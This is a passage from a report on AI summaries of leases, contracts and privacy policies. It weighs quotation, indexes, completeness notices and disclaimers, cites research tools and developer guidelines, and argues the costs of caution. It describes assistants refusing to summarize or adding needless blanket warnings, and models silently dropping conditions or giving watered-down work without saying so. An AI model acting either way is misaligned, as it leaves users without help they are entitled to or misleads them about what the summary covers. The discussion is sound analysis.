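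On Wikipedia's policy on neutral writing, which runs to about 15,000 words, both scores were above 0.94, which is encouraging. But the coverage score includes only passages that the model marked at the start, so an instruction it overlooked then wouldn't lower the score. Rereading the unmarked text addresses this gap, though a model that missed a sentence once may well miss it again.

Even a complete set of exact quotations can mislead if a definition elsewhere changes what the words mean, as with "family member" in the subletting clause. The program could also copy the definition of every defined term in a quotation and any clause the quotation refers to. This is easy if the drafter capitalized defined terms and numbered the cross-references, and much harder otherwise.

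The same problem arises when a later clause begins "notwithstanding clause 14", or when the landlord and tenant have changed the lease by letter. Changes made by letter don't appear in the lease, so even copying the lease word for word would miss them.

Readers may also struggle to combine several rules, even when they have the right ones. Sun and colleagues tested this with the language model DeepSeek-V4 and the roughly 60,000-word labour agreement of the NBA, the American basketball league. The model had to decide whether proposed transactions were allowed and, if not, which one broke the rules and which team was responsible. It got 65.6% of the single-transaction problems completely right when their system selected the applicable rules, and 54.1% when it had no rules. Over all 156 problems, which included harder ones with several transactions, the figures were 44.2% and 42.9%, a difference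 of two problems.

The test suggests that a tenant could read three accurate clauses about ending her lease and still work out the wrong date. It didn't test quotation, though, because it included only the action part of each rule, without the condition or original wording.

People also have trouble with legal language, which makes quotations hard to understand. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026), in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, make this criticism of PriBot, an earlier chatbot that answered questions with sentences quoted from a privacy policy. Their own tool explains the policy in simpler words and cites the text if the user asks for it. For a binding clause, it seems safer to show the quotation first and the explanation below it. Otherwise a tenant who doesn't ask for the text sees only the paraphrase, which may omit the condition.

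### Declining but still helping

Some documents contain so many binding sentences that quoting them all hardly shortens the text. If 2,400 of a lease's 3,000 words bind the tenant, a summary that quotes them all is still 2,400 words long. The tenant would probably be better off with the full lease and help finding the parts she needs.

The simplest help is an index, which a program can build from the clause headings so that every numbered clause has an entry. The assistant can then add cross-references such as "Subletting: clause 14; for 'family member', see clause 1". Since the index doesn't state any rules, it can't leave out part of one. It works less well when a badly organized contract puts an important duty under "Miscellaneous".

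In a guided reading, the assistant takes the reader through the text itself and answers questions. Freiberger and colleagues built PRISMe, which does this for privacy policies as people browse the web. It offers a quick overall assessment, a more detailed dashboard, and a chat. The 22 participants in their study valued the overview and the chance to ask questions, but some worried that the chat's answers might be made up.

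The researchers then changed the chat so that it answered from passages retrieved from the policy, and ran the participants' questions again. The hallucinations disappeared, but some questions that went beyond the policy now got the reply that it "does not provide sufficient context to reliably answer this question". This is honest but may leave the reader stuck if the policy refers to a law for the details, as IEEE's did. A more useful reply would name the law and offer to look there.

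A question-answering tool can also miss a term that is in the document. *Demo* (Chen, Ali and colleagues, 2025) presents TOSense, a browser extension for reading terms of service. TOSense finds the sentence closest in meaning to the user's question, and another model rates that sentence's relevance from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.3, TOSense replies that it found no valid answer.

TOSense's highest accuracy was 44.5%, on Microsoft's terms. On X's terms, its accuracy ranged from 18.5% to 26%. These figures overstate its accuracy, because an answer counted as correct if it was on the same topic as the sentence the question was based on. TOSense uses small, cheap models, and a current assistant would probably do much better. But when any such tool wrongly reports that it found nothing, the user may conclude that the contract has no such term.

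Sun and colleagues explain why searching by similarity is particularly risky for rules. In one of their examples, a Wikipedia sentence called Hamas a "militant organization". The search returned advice on describing political movements but missed the rule that applied, which was about presenting disputed descriptions as fact and shared few words with the sentence. When their system instead checked whether each rule's condition was met, DeepSeek-V4 fixed 68.2% of 107 neutrality violations, compared with 60.8% with the best similarity search. Similarly, a tenant who asks whether her sister can stay may need a clause that refers only to "occupation by third parties".

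Offering an alternative also makes sense when the assistant can't read the text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user holds a printed page up to a camera and glare hides the words. In the approved reply, the assistant asks the user to adjust the page or read it aloud. Saying only that it can't see the page counts as a violation.

### Completeness notices and disclaimers

Compare two sentences that an assistant might put under a lease summary:

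- "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information."
- "This summary doesn't cover clauses 18 to 21, on renewal and ending the lease. Clause 19 contains a deadline."

The general disclaimer applies equally to every summary, so it doesn't show the tenant where to look. She would have to read the whole lease to follow its advice, and would lose the time the summary saved. The completeness notice instead points her to four clauses. ChatGPT carries a general disclaimer, which OpenAI describes as separate from the model's answers. The disclaimer may help OpenAI in a legal dispute, although Air Canada was held liable in *Moffatt* even though it had provided a more specific link to the correct policy.

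A completeness notice can list only recorded gaps. Software can record that a file didn't load, that a document exceeded the input limit, or that nothing in the summary came from pages 9 to 12. ChatGPT, for example, cuts very long conversations to fit, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know this has happened or which parts remain available to the model. Since the software selects what to keep, it could also show users what it removed.

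Omissions inside a paraphrase are harder to report. A model that drops the requirement for the landlord's consent because it looks minor keeps no record of the omission. Asking it "did you leave anything out?" is unreliable, because LLM judges answer that kind of vague question badly. Comparing the summary with a list of the document's clauses is a better basis for the omission notice than the model's own answer.

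A notice about omissions can also make readers trust the rest of a summary too much. A tenant who reads that the summary leaves out clauses 18 to 21 may infer that it covers all the others fully. It would be more accurate for the assistant to write, "I know of these gaps, and I have shortened the other clauses."

It is uncertain how many readers act on either kind of message. Freiberger and colleagues provide indirect evidence from shortened privacy policies. They report that highlighting the most critical practices can make readers more aware of them, but removing well-known facts to make the critical ones stand out can reduce awareness overall. This may be because readers don't fill in from memory what a short version leaves out. Bedi and colleagues found that flags showed clinicians more omissions but didn't clearly improve the clinicians' summaries. Both results suggest that the 80% in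 the table above is optimistic.

Some warnings about omissions never reach the reader. OpenAI tells its models to produce exactly what a developer requested, with no surrounding text, when another program will process the output. This is sensible for computer code, but if hospital software requests "just the summary" and pastes it into a patient's chart, the model would have to leave out any remark about missing pages. Developers can avoid this by adding a separate output field for skipped passages and displaying it beside the summary.

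### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both require some honesty from their models about giving incomplete help, and both discourage unnecessary warnings. Their documents describe intended behavior, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described.

OpenAI defines a lie of omission as deliberately "withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". An omitted exception would often be material in this sense, because the tenant would understand her lease differently if she knew about it. But the definition covers only deliberate withholding, and most of the omissions in this report seem to come from selecting what is most salient or from lack of space.

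An example about length gives a more practical rule. A user asks the model to rename all the variables in a program that is too long for one reply. The approved answer explains the limit, does the first part and offers to continue. It is a violation to refuse, to break off in the middle, or to say the file is too long and supply an abridged version.

The example doesn't directly apply to a person who asks for a summary, because she has asked for an abridged version, but it does apply to a tenant who asks for a list of everything her lease requires her to do. If that list is too long for one reply, the assistant should deliver it in parts instead of choosing the ten duties that look most important.

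OpenAI also tells the assistant to express uncertainty when this would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could have serious consequences. In the same document, it warns against excessive hedging and disclaimers, which waste time and can seem condescending, but asks for a concise disclaimer on legal and medical topics. Its instruction to leave out inessential details the assistant is unsure about is riskier for contracts. Leaving out a date may be fine in a history answer, but a lease condition often looks inessential until the tenant needs it.

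These details come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that couldn't reason before answering, so some of the examples may have changed. The notes also describe a March 2026 update to a ChatGPT model that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". A developer who trains a model to add fewer caveats of its own should test whether it has also started to drop caveats from the documents it summarizes.

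Writing for Anthropic, Askell and colleagues say that if Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, though it doesn't have to give its reasons. They criticize both doing "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why" and adding unnecessary warnings.

They rule out creating false impressions through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis", which fits a half-truth such as "the tenant shall not sublet the flat" quite well. They also list summaries among the things that should not be deceptive. But they define deception as an attempt to create a false belief, so an accidental omission doesn't count, as under OpenAI's definition. That leaves a duty to volunteer information the user would want, which they call weak. Other considerations can outweigh it, including that the information isn't "helpful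 enough to be worth including".

Summarizers go wrong at that last judgement. A model could follow both documents sincerely and still leave out the landlord's consent because it misjudged how much the consent mattered. Rules on honesty can make an assistant disclose the gaps it detects. To reduce the gaps it misses, developers need better extraction, prompts that ask for conditions and exceptions, and checks of the summary against the source.

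### The case against caution

The case for quoting, warning or declining is weaker when the reader would not otherwise read the document, and most people don't. Chen and colleagues cite a study of online terms in which 86% of users spent less than a minute reading and 93% accepted, even though the researchers had deliberately included unreasonable clauses. They also cite an estimate that an American internet user would need 201 hours a year to read every privacy policy she encountered. Such users would still learn far more from a summary that omits one condition in ten than they would on their own.

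The office manager's contract shows how strong this argument is. If she wouldn't have read it, she wouldn't know about the deadline, and with the same 40% chance of finding out in time, her expected loss would be $7,200. The plain summary cuts that to $360, which is $285 worse than careful reading but $6,840 better than no reading. Averaged over many such managers, the summary does more good than harm unless at least 96% of them would otherwise have read the contract.

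An assistant that refuses to summarize contracts would do harm. Some people would read the contract themselves, but many would sign it unread or use a less careful tool. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

If an assistant puts a warning under every summary, including summaries of recipes and newsletters, a tenant has little reason to notice the one under the summary of her lease. People may learn to skip these warnings, much as they skip the terms themselves. This is a good reason to reserve warnings for documents with something at stake, and to name the clause in question.

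The argument is much weaker against quotation. Quoting the renewal clause reduces the expected loss from $360 to $36 and adds about a dollar's worth of reading time, whether or not the manager would have read the contract. Quotation also suits people who read for less than a minute, if the assistant quotes only the two or three terms that could cost them most and puts them at the top. An 80-word clause takes 20 seconds to read at a normal speed of around 240 words a minute.

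The figures on unread terms also may not hold for leases, employment contracts or hospital instructions, because they come from online services, where a user usually can't negotiate and rarely suffers for not reading. Unlike someone who clicks "accept" on a music app, a tenant who asks an assistant to explain her lease has shown that she wants to know what it says, and she might well have read at least part of it without the assistant.

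A summary could also make some readers worse off by giving them false confidence. A tenant who knows that she hasn't read her lease may ask the landlord before her sister moves in. If she has read in a summary that she may sublet to family, she has no reason to ask. False confidence would lower the manager's 40% chance of finding out in time. If that chance fell to zero, her expected loss would rise from $360 to $600 with the plain summary, and would be $60 with the clause quoted. Both are far below the $7,200 she risks by reading nothing.
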